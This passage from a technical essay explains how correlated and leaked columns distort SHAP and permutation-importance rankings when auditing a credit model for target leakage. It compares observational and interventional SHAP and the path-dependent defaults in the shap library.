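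Real leaks are rarely exact copies, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree when leaked columns are correlated. Gregorutti and colleagues considered two columns that have the same correlation $\tau$ with the outcome and a correlation of $c$ with each other. Each gets a weight of $\tau/(1+c)$, so its importance falls as $c$ rises. If two leaked columns have $\tau=0.6$ and $c=0.9$, each has a permutation importance of $2(0.6/1.9)^2\approx0.20$. A legitimate column that is independent of both and has a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcome scores higher, at $2\times0.4^2=0.32$. With five such leaked columns, the importance of each drops to about 0.03. These formulas assume an ideal model that has learned the true relationship. Gregorutti and colleagues noted that nobody had proved that a random forest's scores converge to these values.

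### How other models share the credit

Ridge regression is the worst case for an auditor because it divides the credit as evenly as possible. The lasso instead penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, so one weight of 1 and five weights of 0.2 have the same penalty. Zou and Hastie showed that it therefore has no unique solution for identical columns. When columns are highly correlated but not identical, it tends to keep one, more or less arbitrarily, and drop the rest. The leak then appears as a single long bar, which helps the audit if the remaining column has a revealing name.

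Explainable boosting machines, a type of generalized additive model, are designed to share credit evenly among correlated columns. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* by adding an exact copy of a predictive column. The model attributed half of the signal to each column.

Random forests probably also spread credit fairly evenly among near-copies. They train each tree separately, so a near-copy that happens to be chosen over the others in one tree has no advantage in the next, and the credit should even out over many trees.

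Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, trains its trees in sequence, and each tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) that this favors whichever near-copy the model happens to use first. The first tree removes part of the signal that the copies share. What remains fits the column already in use slightly better than the others, so later trees tend to choose it again. In their simulations, one column's share of its group's importance grew steadily as they added trees to a single sequence, but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the results.

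A bigger model therefore doesn't solve the problem. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of the nine methods they compared. (It also made larger prediction errors than an ordinary tuned model, so this was not a comparison of equally good models.)

A companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), estimates how strong this favoritism is. Once the first tree has split on one column, the others in the group are useful only for the part of their variation that this column doesn't explain. If the correlation is $\rho$, that part is $1-\rho^2$. Assuming that splits follow this pattern and that attribution is proportional to the number of splits, the favored column's attribution exceeds that of each other column by a factor of

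$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9 this is about 5.3, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

The measured ratios were much smaller. In XGBoost models with groups of five columns and a correlation of 0.9, the favored column had 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as the others, depending on tree depth. Both assumptions are too strong. The formula assumes that a tree captures all of a column's signal, but a single yes/no split on a normally distributed column captures at most $2/\pi$ of its variance, or about 64%. The attribution per split also varied considerably between columns. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction, which seems fair.

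This difference could determine whether the lender's audit catches the leak. Suppose five near-copies of $Z$ share the leak's 0.80 in a boosted model. With the formula's predicted ratio of 5.3, the favored copy would get about 0.45 and still rank above the debt-to-income ratio, which has 0.32. With a ratio of 2, which is typical of the measurements, the favored copy would get about 0.27 and rank below debt-to-income. In practice, then, favoritism is probably too weak to expose this leak.

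### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Which column gets the advantage depends on small accidents of training, such as which rows the software samples. Retraining with a different random seed can therefore reverse the order of two correlated columns while the predictions hardly change. Caraker and colleagues proved in May 2026 that no ranking can avoid this problem without giving something up. They define three requirements:

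- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one column above another whenever that model gives the first column more importance.
- A ranking is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- A ranking is *complete* if it decides every pair of columns and leaves no ties.

The proof starts with two correlated columns. Suppose that training can produce one model that gives more importance to the first column and another that gives more to the second. A complete ranking has to place one column higher, say the first. If the ranking is stable, it places the first column higher for both models, so it is not faithful to the model that gives more importance to the second.

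The theorem is correct, and the researchers checked it in the proof-checking language Lean. But it follows almost immediately from the assumption that retraining can reverse the order of the two columns, so the practical question is how often that happens. When the columns play exactly the same role in the data and the algorithm treats all columns alike, retraining reverses them half the time, because each is equally likely to rank higher. This is why the paper calls such rankings a coin flip.

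Most pairs are not symmetric, and reversals become rarer as the difference between the columns' real effects grows. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, a difference of 0.2 between the two columns' true weights was enough to stop reversals altogether. At a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in weights, reversals occurred 48% of the time in one experiment but never in another from the same paper, so it is unclear how much the effects of two highly correlated columns must differ before their order becomes stable.

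In real data, correlated columns also switched order more often when their importance was similar. In a breast cancer dataset, the tumor cell measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their order reversed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, and its order reversed in only 2%. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, three pairs of columns had correlations of at least 0.5, and none was unstable. The borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, so it always ranked higher.

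Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of columns with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 columns and 93% among the rest.

A dataset counts toward these figures if it has even one unstable pair of columns, including a pair near the bottom of the chart, and a wide table has many pairs. The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair that is truly unstable. However, chance can also push a fairly stable pair over the threshold. A pair with a true reversal rate of 5% would exceed it about one time in 13, and some of the datasets have thousands of pairs. The survey shows that unstable rankings are common, but not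 that the top of the chart is unstable in two-thirds of datasets.

Explanations of single cases can change too. In simulated loan applications with five correlated income columns, the top reason given for rejection varied across 25 retrained models for 43% of rejected applicants.

### When an innocent column takes the credit

A reversal between two leaked columns does little harm to an audit. Collection calls and late fees are both suspicious, so either one at the top of the chart should prompt the auditor to check when the lender recorded it. A reversal matters much more when one of the columns is legitimate. Suppose the lender also has a credit score from the day of the application, which correlates with later collection calls because weaker borrowers tend to have lower scores. One training run might rank the calls first, while another might rank the credit score first and the calls so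 far down that the auditor doesn't check them.

Caraker and colleagues describe a similar audit, in which a regulator uses SHAP to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for a protected attribute such as race. If the stand-in and an innocent column are correlated and about equally important, an audit of one model has a 50% chance of flagging the stand-in, and two auditors who train the same model with different seeds can reach opposite conclusions. The same reasoning applies to a leak if it is correlated with a legitimate column and about equally important. A strong leak is unlikely to meet this condition, since a column such as the number of collection calls should predict default far better than any credit score. A weak leak, such as a notes field that staff fill in for only some of the borrowers who fall behind, might meet it.

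The chart from each of these runs can be right about its own model. If it ranks the credit score first, that model may use the credit score more and the leak less. (Some versions of SHAP assign importance to columns that a model doesn't use at all, which would mislead an auditor about even a single model.) But lenders retrain their models, and a chart that shows no sign of a leak in the March model is weak evidence about the April model, even if the data team changed only the seed.

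Common ways of removing correlated columns can make the problem worse. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) recommends combining SHAP with a correlation analysis. It takes the 25 columns with the highest SHAP importance and removes the lower-ranked column of each highly correlated pair, unless that column is in the top ten. If a leak ranks above an innocent proxy, this rule keeps the leak and may remove the proxy. If both columns are leaked, removing one shifts its importance to the other, but the remaining column may have the less revealing name.

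A simulation published in June 2026 shows that importance rankings can go badly wrong under ordinary levels of correlation. For *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog Bank Underground, Cickovic and Serafino generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 columns. The columns were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. The correlated dataset had a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a smaller number of stronger correlations, a pattern they consider typical of credit-risk data. The outcome was a weighted sum of the columns plus noise, so the true order of importance was known.

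They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the columns with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one column varies. To compare each ranking with the true one, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

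The agreement was close to 1 for every method when columns were independent, but the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, and in some runs the agreement was negative. In many runs, columns that were truly among the three most important fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and columns with little or no real effect often rose into the top ranks. In a leak audit, a leaked column can therefore rank low while a harmless one ranks near the top.

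The experiment is harsher on the methods than an audit would be, because it compares their rankings with the weights that generated the data, whereas an auditor wants to know which columns the model uses. Suppose only the first of the five copies of $Z$ had generated the outcome. The ridge model would still use all five equally, and SHAP would correctly show this, but its ranking would agree poorly with the true weights. So part of the fall in agreement may come from what the models learned rather than from the attribution methods. Cickovic and Serafino attribute the fall to mild correlation, averaging around 0.20, but the few stronger correlations in the same dataset may have caused much of it.

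### Averaging over retrained models

One way to get a stable ranking is to train several models and average their SHAP values. DASH, a procedure developed by Caraker and colleagues, trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, selects up to 30 that rely on different columns, and averages their signed SHAP values row by row. On the breast cancer data, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.925 with DASH, compared with 0.376 for the usual method of explaining only the best model. Retraining one model with different seeds and averaging the results gave 0.862, and on simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 it did as well as DASH. Most of the benefit therefore comes from averaging over independently trained models, which a data team can do without the rest of the procedure.

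Some pairs of columns need averages over many models before their ranking is stable. Perimeter and area in the breast cancer data still swapped ranks 30% of the time between averages of 25 models. The companion paper reports no reversals with 50, but the pool held only 50 models, so there was presumably no second average of that size to compare. The paper's formula for the number of models needed gives about 120 for this pair.

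Averaging makes the importance scores more stable but still divides the leak's credit among its copies. If five near-copies each rank highest in about the same number of models, the average gives each about a fifth of the credit, which is 0.16 in the lender's example. The debt-to-income ratio then ranks first, as it did with ridge, and this result is reproducible. A single boosted model would at least have given one copy a longer bar. An auditor may learn more by looking at the 25 charts separately, since a leaked column that reaches the top of even one chart is worth checking for timing.

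### Adding the columns back together

Dilution calls for a different remedy, which is to score related columns as a group. For a group $G$ and a dataset of $n$ rows, add the signed SHAP values of the group's columns in each row, and only then take the absolute value and average over the rows:

$$I_G=\frac1n\sum_{r=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{j\in G}\phi_j^{(r)}\Bigr|$$

For the five copies of $Z$, this gives 0.80, which puts the leak back at the top of the chart. Bosschieter and colleagues proposed the same calculation for generalized additive models, using each column's contribution instead of its SHAP value.

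It matters whether the columns' signed SHAP values are added before or after taking absolute values. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* reports that SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated columns a positive value and the other a negative one. For instance, an unpenalized regression could give two near-copies of $Z$ weights of 3 and −2, which together have almost the same effect as a single weight of 1. Their bars would be about 2.4 and 1.6 long. Adding the bars gives 4.0, five times the pair's real effect, whereas adding the signed values first gives about 0.8.

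Bosschieter and colleagues found a clear case of dilution in a study of adolescents, where their model predicted a symptom of depression from 154 columns. The most important single column was emotional stability, a personality trait. The most important group, however, was life events and trauma. Its columns are mostly highly correlated, and only five of them ranked in the top 20. None of these columns was a leak, but a leak spread over a dozen of them would have been just as easy to miss in a ranking of single columns.

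Grouping correlated columns can also hide a leak, because signals with opposite signs cancel. In one of their simulations, the outcome depended on which of two highly correlated columns was larger, and the pair's group importance was lower than that of either column alone. A leak can take this form when, for example, a model compares the date of a borrower's last payment with the due date. The two dates rise together but might push the score in opposite directions. An auditor should therefore check each column's importance as well as the group's.

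Permutation importance can also work on groups. If a single shuffle moves all five copies of $Z$ together, the mean squared error rises by the full 2.00. Shuffling each copy independently raises it by only 1.20, because the unrelated replacement values partly average out. The alternative is to drop the whole group and retrain. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) suggests shuffling when the groups are nearly uncorrelated with one another, since it takes less computing time, and retraining when they are correlated, because shuffling can then mislead.

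All three calculations depend on the group being complete. Suppose the auditor recognizes four of the five copies of $Z$ and misses the last:

| Test | Group of all five copies | Group of four copies | Legitimate column $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value of summed SHAP | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling together | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Rise in squared error after dropping and retraining | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

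The leak still ranks highest in the first two tests. Dropping the four recognized copies and retraining does not reveal it at all, because the model relies on the fifth copy instead. An auditor who saw no loss of accuracy might even conclude that the leak had never mattered.

Clustering columns by their correlations can miss part of a leaking group, because related leaks may not correlate strongly. For example, a flag for accounts sent to a collections agency and a running total of late fees come from the same missed payments, but so few accounts are sent to collections that the flag is 0 for nearly all of them, and its correlation with the total may be modest. Caraker and colleagues suggest looking for columns that are important on average but whose SHAP values vary a lot between retrained models, since this often indicates a correlated group. That can't help with a model such as ridge regression,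 which divides the credit among correlated columns the same way every time.

Cickovic and Serafino favor reporting importance by group, but they warn that with many correlated columns, defining meaningful groups can become a research task. A group can also be too broad. If the lender puts collection calls and the credit score in one group called "payment behavior", the group's high importance looks reasonable and the leak is hidden again. For finding leaks, the most useful groups would contain columns filled in because of the same event, such as everything the lender's software records after a missed payment. But a data team that knows its columns well enough to define those groups already knows which columns are filled in too late to use.

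## Do observational and interventional SHAP agree about a leak?

When five copies of a leak shared the model's weight equally, observational and interventional SHAP gave the same results. They disagree when a model uses only one of several correlated columns, which can easily happen during a leak audit. If a data team removes a leaked column and retrains, the new model can get much of the same information from a proxy. Interventional SHAP then gives the removed column no credit, while observational SHAP can give it almost half.

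### Two ways to fill in an unknown column

Both versions use the same Shapley formula and differ only in the value function $v(S)$, the expected output when only the columns in $S$ are known. For observational SHAP, which many papers call conditional SHAP, it is

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

For interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, it is

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

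Here $x_S$ stands for the row's actual values in the known columns, and $X_{\bar S}$ for values of the unknown columns drawn from the background data.

Suppose the only known column is the number of collection calls, and the borrower had three. Observational SHAP averages the model's output over borrowers who really had three calls, most of whom also paid late fees. Interventional SHAP changes only the number of calls to three for every borrower in the background data, then averages the outputs. Late fees are then only as common as in the whole dataset. Overwriting the calls breaks the link between the known and unknown columns, although the unknown columns keep their correlations with one another. It can also produce off-manifold rows, which combine values unlikely to occur together in real data.

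Observational SHAP avoids such rows but is much harder to compute. The conditional distribution is typically unknown, so the explainer has to estimate it (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that using only exact matches in the training data can fail badly. If every value in a row is unique, fixing any one column leaves only that row to average over. The first column in each ordering then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orderings gives every column the same attribution. Averaging over rows with similar values avoids this, but in their example the attributions changed with the definition of "similar".

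### A leak and its proxy

Let $L$ be the number of collection calls and $P$ the total late fees. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The model uses only the calls, so $f=L$. A borrower with $L=P=2$ has a score of 2, and the average score is 0.

With interventional SHAP, revealing $L$ raises the expected score from 0 to 2 whether $L$ comes before or after $P$, and revealing $P$ never changes it. The leak therefore gets an attribution of 2.0 and the proxy gets 0.

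With observational SHAP, late fees have an effect because they help to predict the number of calls. If only $P=2$ is known, the expected value of $L$ is $0.9\times2=1.8$. The attributions are

$$\phi_L=\tfrac12[2-0]+\tfrac12[2-1.8]=1.1$$

$$\phi_P=\tfrac12[1.8-0]+\tfrac12[2-2]=0.9$$

The proxy gets 45% of the credit for a prediction that does not use it.

Now suppose the data team removes the calls and retrains, and the new model is $f=P$. The results swap. Interventional SHAP gives late fees 2.0 and calls 0, while observational SHAP gives late fees 1.1 and calls 0.9. (The team has to include the removed column in the explanation, because neither version can credit a column that the explainer never receives.)

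The zero is correct because the new model does not use the number of calls. But the model's score still has a correlation of 0.9 with the number of calls, and the late fees field, like the number of calls, will be empty for a new applicant. An auditor would be wrong to take the zero as proof that the team had fixed the leak.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for two standardized columns with correlation $\rho$. For the model $f=\beta_L L+\beta_P P$, the observational value of the leak is

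$$\phi_L=\beta_L L+\frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(\beta_P L-\beta_L P\bigr)$$

The first term is the interventional value, and the second moves credit between the columns. If the model does not use $L$, then $\beta_L=0$ and the observational value reduces to $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_P L$, which is 0.9 here.

Dilution is worse when there are more proxies. Suppose the model uses only $L$ but the table contains four exact copies of it. Interventional SHAP still gives $L$ the full 2.0, but observational SHAP gives it only 0.4, since the five identical columns share the credit equally. Imperfect proxies also dilute the credit. If all five columns have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and a value of 2, observational SHAP gives $L$ about 0.49 and each proxy about 0.38.

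The next table shows the bar lengths for a chart of mean absolute SHAP values. The model also uses the debt-to-income ratio, again with a weight of 0.4. That column is independent of the others, so its bar is 0.32 in every case.

| Model | Interventional, $L$ | Interventional, each proxy | Observational, $L$ | Observational, each proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses $L$ but not its one proxy | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
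| Uses the proxy after the team removes $L$ | 0 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Uses $L$ but not its four exact copies | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the last row, the debt-to-income ratio ranks first in the observational chart. The leak's bars match those of the ridge model with five copies. That model used all five, whereas here the unused copies alone are enough to hide the leak.

### Should an unused column always get zero?

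Sundararajan and Najmi propose an axiom called Dummy, which requires an attribution of zero for every column the model does not use. A model does not use a column if changing that column's value never changes the output, whatever the other columns contain. Interventional SHAP satisfies Dummy and observational SHAP does not, so accepting the axiom would settle the matter in favor of interventional SHAP.

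The failure does not contradict Shapley's original axiom of the same name, which is about the value function rather than the model. That axiom gives a column zero only if revealing the column never changes $v(S)$. When the model was $f=L$, revealing late fees first changed the expected score from 0 to 1.8, so the axiom does not require a zero. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simpler case. Two binary columns are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the model returns the first. For a row where both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and observational SHAP gives each column 0.25.

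The same thing happens in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a lasso model on 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten columns. Observational SHAP gave credit to the other seven as well. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using survey data on 25,535 people. Its inputs were age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body-mass index to the explanation, though not to the model. Interventional SHAP gave it no credit. Observational SHAP gave it some and lowered the importance of the other columns.

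Sundararajan and Najmi worry that if a team excludes a column to make a model fair, a large attribution to that column in such a chart could lead people to believe the model is sensitive to it. A leak audit has the same risk, as the team might look for a bug in code that had removed the column correctly.

One reply is that the axiom should consider the data as well as the model. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker axiom, which requires a column to get zero only if neither the model nor the data distribution changes with it. Late fees don't meet that condition, because the likely number of calls depends on them. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that an auditor should prefer observational SHAP, because the two axioms express different ideas of what it means to use a column.

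Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, raise a practical difficulty that the weaker axiom does not solve. If unused columns can get credit, someone has to decide which ones to include, and that choice affects the other columns' attributions. In the earlier toy model, fever and cough each got 30 points. If the table also contains an exact copy of the cough column, and the model ignores the copy, Kumar and colleagues' formulas for observational SHAP give fever 33.3 points and each cough column 13.3. The two cough columns together get 26.7 points, which is less than the original 30.

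### The dispute over indirect influence

Kumar and colleagues call this disagreement the indirect influence debate. The debate is over whether an explanation should count a column as influential when the model does not use it but does use a column correlated with it.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that a column should be able to get credit even if the model's formula doesn't include it. When columns are strongly related, many different formulas give the same outputs on real data. If late fees always equaled the number of calls, $f=L$ and $f=P$ would make identical predictions. Interventional SHAP would give all the credit to $L$ for the first model and to $P$ for the second, while observational SHAP would explain both models the same way. Frye and colleagues describe observational SHAP as measuring how much the model depends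 on the information in a column, whether or not the column appears in the formula.

They tested this with a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for using the person's sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, presumably because it could infer much the same information from other columns. The interventional importance of sex fell to zero, but the observational explanations of the two models remained similar.

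This is close to what happens when a team removes a leaked column and keeps its proxy, and it is good evidence that a zero in an interventional chart is a poor guide to how much information a column carries. But the argument about identical predictions is weaker for leaks than for fairness. A leaked column is present in past data but missing later, so two models that agree on past data can behave very differently in use. If one column is empty at prediction time and the column that used to match it is not, the lender needs to know which one the model uses.

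Janzing and colleagues defend interventional SHAP with a causal argument that separates the facts about a borrower from the numbers entered into the model. A missed payment leads to both calls and late fees, but changing the number of calls entered into the model does not change the late fees entered, since each is just an input. The explainer should therefore measure what an input does to the output by setting it to the chosen value and leaving the distribution of the other inputs alone. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs determine the output.

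Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, reply that interventional SHAP captures only direct effects. In their example, a model predicts bike rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Interventional SHAP gives the same explanation for two days at 13 degrees Celsius, one in autumn and one in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. They propose causal Shapley values, which also credit a column for its influence on the prediction through other columns that it affects in the real world.

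That solution would not help with the removed leak, because collection calls do not cause late fees and both come from missed payments. When two columns are correlated only because of a common cause, the method gives no credit to the one that the model ignores, so the number of calls would get zero again.

Rozenfeld's main objection to observational SHAP is that it treats correlation as causation. In the two-column case, its values are the average of the causal values under two opposite assumptions, that the first column causes the second and that the second causes the first. Rozenfeld concludes that people should not use the method with correlated columns. This objection is serious for someone who wants to know what would change a prediction, but it matters less for leakage, because a proxy can carry information about the outcome without causing anything.

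Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, favor observational SHAP because they interpret $v(S)$ as a prediction of the model's output from the known columns, and the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, is meant to use this value function but assumes that the columns are independent in order to calculate it. Aas and colleagues showed that its estimates could be far from the intended values when columns were correlated, even for a linear model, and developed better ones.

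Janzing and colleagues answer that observational SHAP was the wrong goal, and that interventional SHAP, which had been treated as an approximation of it, is the right calculation. In their experiments with linear models, interventional SHAP had smaller errors than observational SHAP. But they defined a column's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean, which is the interventional value for a linear model. Aas and colleagues likewise measured errors against the observational value. Both sets of experiments test how closely a method matches the target the researchers chose, so they can't show which target is better.

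Kumar and colleagues reject both sides and call the choice a catch-22. Observational SHAP requires extra modeling of how the columns relate and a decision about which columns to include. Interventional SHAP depends on the model's outputs for combinations of values that were absent from the training data. Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the meaning is clear. Chen and colleagues offer the best reply, arguing that each version has a clear meaning once the user has chosen a question.

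### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and observational SHAP "true to the data", and they illustrate each with an experiment.

In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's columns by SHAP value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time in that order. The ranking from interventional SHAP reduced the predicted log odds of default much faster. (The log odds are the scale on which logistic regression adds up its columns.)

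The result was almost certain in advance. In such a linear model, setting a column to its average lowers the log odds by exactly its interventional SHAP value, so no other ranking could reduce them faster. The experiment is still useful for leak audits because it resembles what happens when a leaked column is empty and the lender's software fills it with the average. If several leaked columns are empty at once, the auditor can add their signed SHAP values to find the total change in the score.

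The other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues chose 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They trained a lasso model to predict the simulated response, then ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value, once with each method. Counting from the top down to each position, the observational ranking included more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking.

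Lasso may have dropped a gene that mattered and kept a correlated one that did not. Observational SHAP could give some credit to the dropped gene. Similarly, if lasso had dropped a leaked column called "collection_calls" and kept a late-fee column with an uninformative name, observational SHAP could put a name that an auditor recognizes on the chart. But this advantage depends partly on the model. Chen and colleagues also tried the elastic net, which tends to spread weight over correlated columns, and found that it reflected the correlations better than lasso even with interventional SHAP.

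### Which version answers which question about a leak?

An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a particular column should choose interventional SHAP. It also suits the related question of how predictions would change if that column were empty. A zero in the global chart is informative here, though only about the column itself. (Even a column that the model uses can get a zero in some circumstances.)

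Observational SHAP is more useful when a team has already removed a leak and wants to know whether its information still reaches the model. The explanation has to include the removed column, which will probably get some credit even if the model is clean, because any model that predicts default well will give higher scores to borrowers who later receive collection calls. Suppose a clean model uses only a legitimate column that has a correlation of 0.4 with the number of calls. For a borrower with a value of 2 in both, observational SHAP gives the legitimate column 1.6 and the calls 0.4.

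SHAP provides no benchmark for judging whether a feature's credit is larger than legitimate predictors could explain, which is what matters here. It may not be worth the trouble for this purpose, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find stand-ins for an excluded column. In the lender's case, the correlation of 0.9 between late fees and calls would have been enough to raise suspicion.

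Observational SHAP can also show which columns carry information about the outcome. Frye and colleagues showed this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes/no columns about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of columns and calculated how much accuracy each column added on average. The original forest's observational SHAP values agreed with these gains. A strong leak should therefore rank high in a chart of observational SHAP values, unless the credit is split among many proxies.

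*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) splits each observational SHAP value into a direct part, which comes from putting the column's value into the model, and an indirect part, which comes through correlated columns. For the model $f=P$, the late fees have a direct part of 1.1 and the removed calls have an indirect part of 0.9. An auditor could see from this that the model doesn't use the calls but that its output is closely related to them. The direct parts differ from interventional SHAP values, which would be 2.0 for the late fees. The method needs the same difficult estimates as observational SHAP.

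### What the shap library calculates by default

Many auditors leave this choice to the software's default settings. In the Python library shap, TreeExplainer handles tree ensembles, and its default setting is "auto", according to the SHAP documentation. With this setting, TreeExplainer calculates interventional SHAP if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it uses "tree_path_dependent", which is neither interventional nor observational. The developers added "auto" in version 0.47, released in March 2025, and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list version 0.52, from May 2026, as the latest. Another library, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method by default.

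The path-dependent method follows each tree from the top. At a split on a known column, it takes the branch that matches the row. At a split on an unknown column, it takes both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each. The model already stores these counts, so the method needs no background data.

A small tree shows how this differs from the other two versions. Let $L$ and $P$ be yes/no flags for collection calls and late fees. Each flag is "yes" for half the borrowers, and the two flags match for 90% of borrowers. The score is 100 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise, so the average score is 45. The tree splits on $L$ first, then on $P$ for borrowers with calls.

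Take a borrower with two "yes" flags. If only $L$ is known, the method goes down the "yes" branch, where 90% of the training rows also have late fees, and expects a score of 90. Observational SHAP would give the same number. If only $P$ is known, the method reaches the split on $L$ first and divides evenly between its branches. It expects a score of 50, as interventional SHAP would. The attributions are

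$$\phi_L=\tfrac12[90-45]+\tfrac12[100-50]=47.5$$

$$\phi_P=\tfrac12[50-45]+\tfrac12[100-90]=7.5$$

The two flags play the same role in both the score and the data, so observational and interventional SHAP both give each flag 27.5. The path-dependent method gives the first flag more than six times as much credit as the second. If the tree had split on $P$ first, these credits would be reversed, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

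This also explains why researchers classify the method differently. Kumar and colleagues group it with the conditional methods, while Frye and colleagues found that it roughly followed the interventional values in their drug experiment. There, the method gave the most predictive column more credit than interventional SHAP did, and gave the others somewhat less. Frye and colleagues attribute this to trees splitting on strong predictors first. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, Scott Lundberg, the library's creator, explained that the method assumes the data follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

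For a strong leak in a single column, this bias probably helps the audit, because trees tend to split on that column early. It hurts when trees split on a harmless-looking proxy first and use the leak further down. The effect will be smaller in an ensemble whose trees split in different orders. Supplying background data removes the bias, and the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random rows.

None of TreeExplainer's settings will reveal a leak that the team has removed. Interventional SHAP gives an unused column zero by design. The path-dependent method also gives it zero because, as Kumar and colleagues note, the trees hold no information about columns they don't use. For linear models, shap's "correlation_dependent" option does credit unused columns. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* explains that this option calculates the observational value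 function by assuming that the columns follow a multivariate normal distribution. That assumption fits the worked example of calls and late fees, but not a real column of collection calls, which is mostly zeros. For a tree ensemble, an auditor who wants observational values needs a different tool, such as Aas and colleagues' R package shapr.

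## What happens when the explainer tests rows that cannot occur?

Interventional SHAP and permutation importance both replace a column's values with values from other rows. Suppose a hospital table has an admission date and a discharge date, and patients arrive evenly over a year and stay a few days. Shuffling the discharge dates then puts discharge before admission in about half of the rows. These impossible rows are off-manifold. Interventional SHAP also creates them when it keeps one date from the row being explained and takes the other from the background data.

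The model's output for an impossible row still counts toward the attribution. Training does not constrain that output, because the training error depends only on real rows. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Engineered columns make impossible rows almost unavoidable. Kumar and colleagues consider a column that is the product of two others, where nearly any replacement value breaks the formula. A lender's table with columns for debt, income and their ratio has the same problem.

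### Three models that agree on every real row

Let $L$ and $P$ again be yes/no flags for collection calls and late fees, both leaked, but suppose they now always match and each is "yes" for half the borrowers. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the models $f=L$, $f=P$ and $f=L\times P$ give the same prediction for every real borrower.

For a borrower with two "yes" flags, each model returns 1. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP has 0.5 to divide between the flags. In the product model, if only $L$ is known, interventional SHAP sets it to 1 and draws $P$ from the background data, where it is "yes" half the time. The other half of the draws create impossible rows, with $L$ "yes" and $P$ "no". The expected output stays at 0.5, so $L$ gets no credit when it is revealed first. Revealing $P$ then raises the output to 1. Each flag therefore gets 0 in one order and 0.5 in the other, which averages to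 0.25. Observational SHAP divides the 0.5 equally for all three models, as it does for any pair of identical columns.

| Model | Interventional, $L$ | Interventional, $P$ | Observational, $L$ | Observational, $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f=L$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $f=P$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $f=L\times P$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

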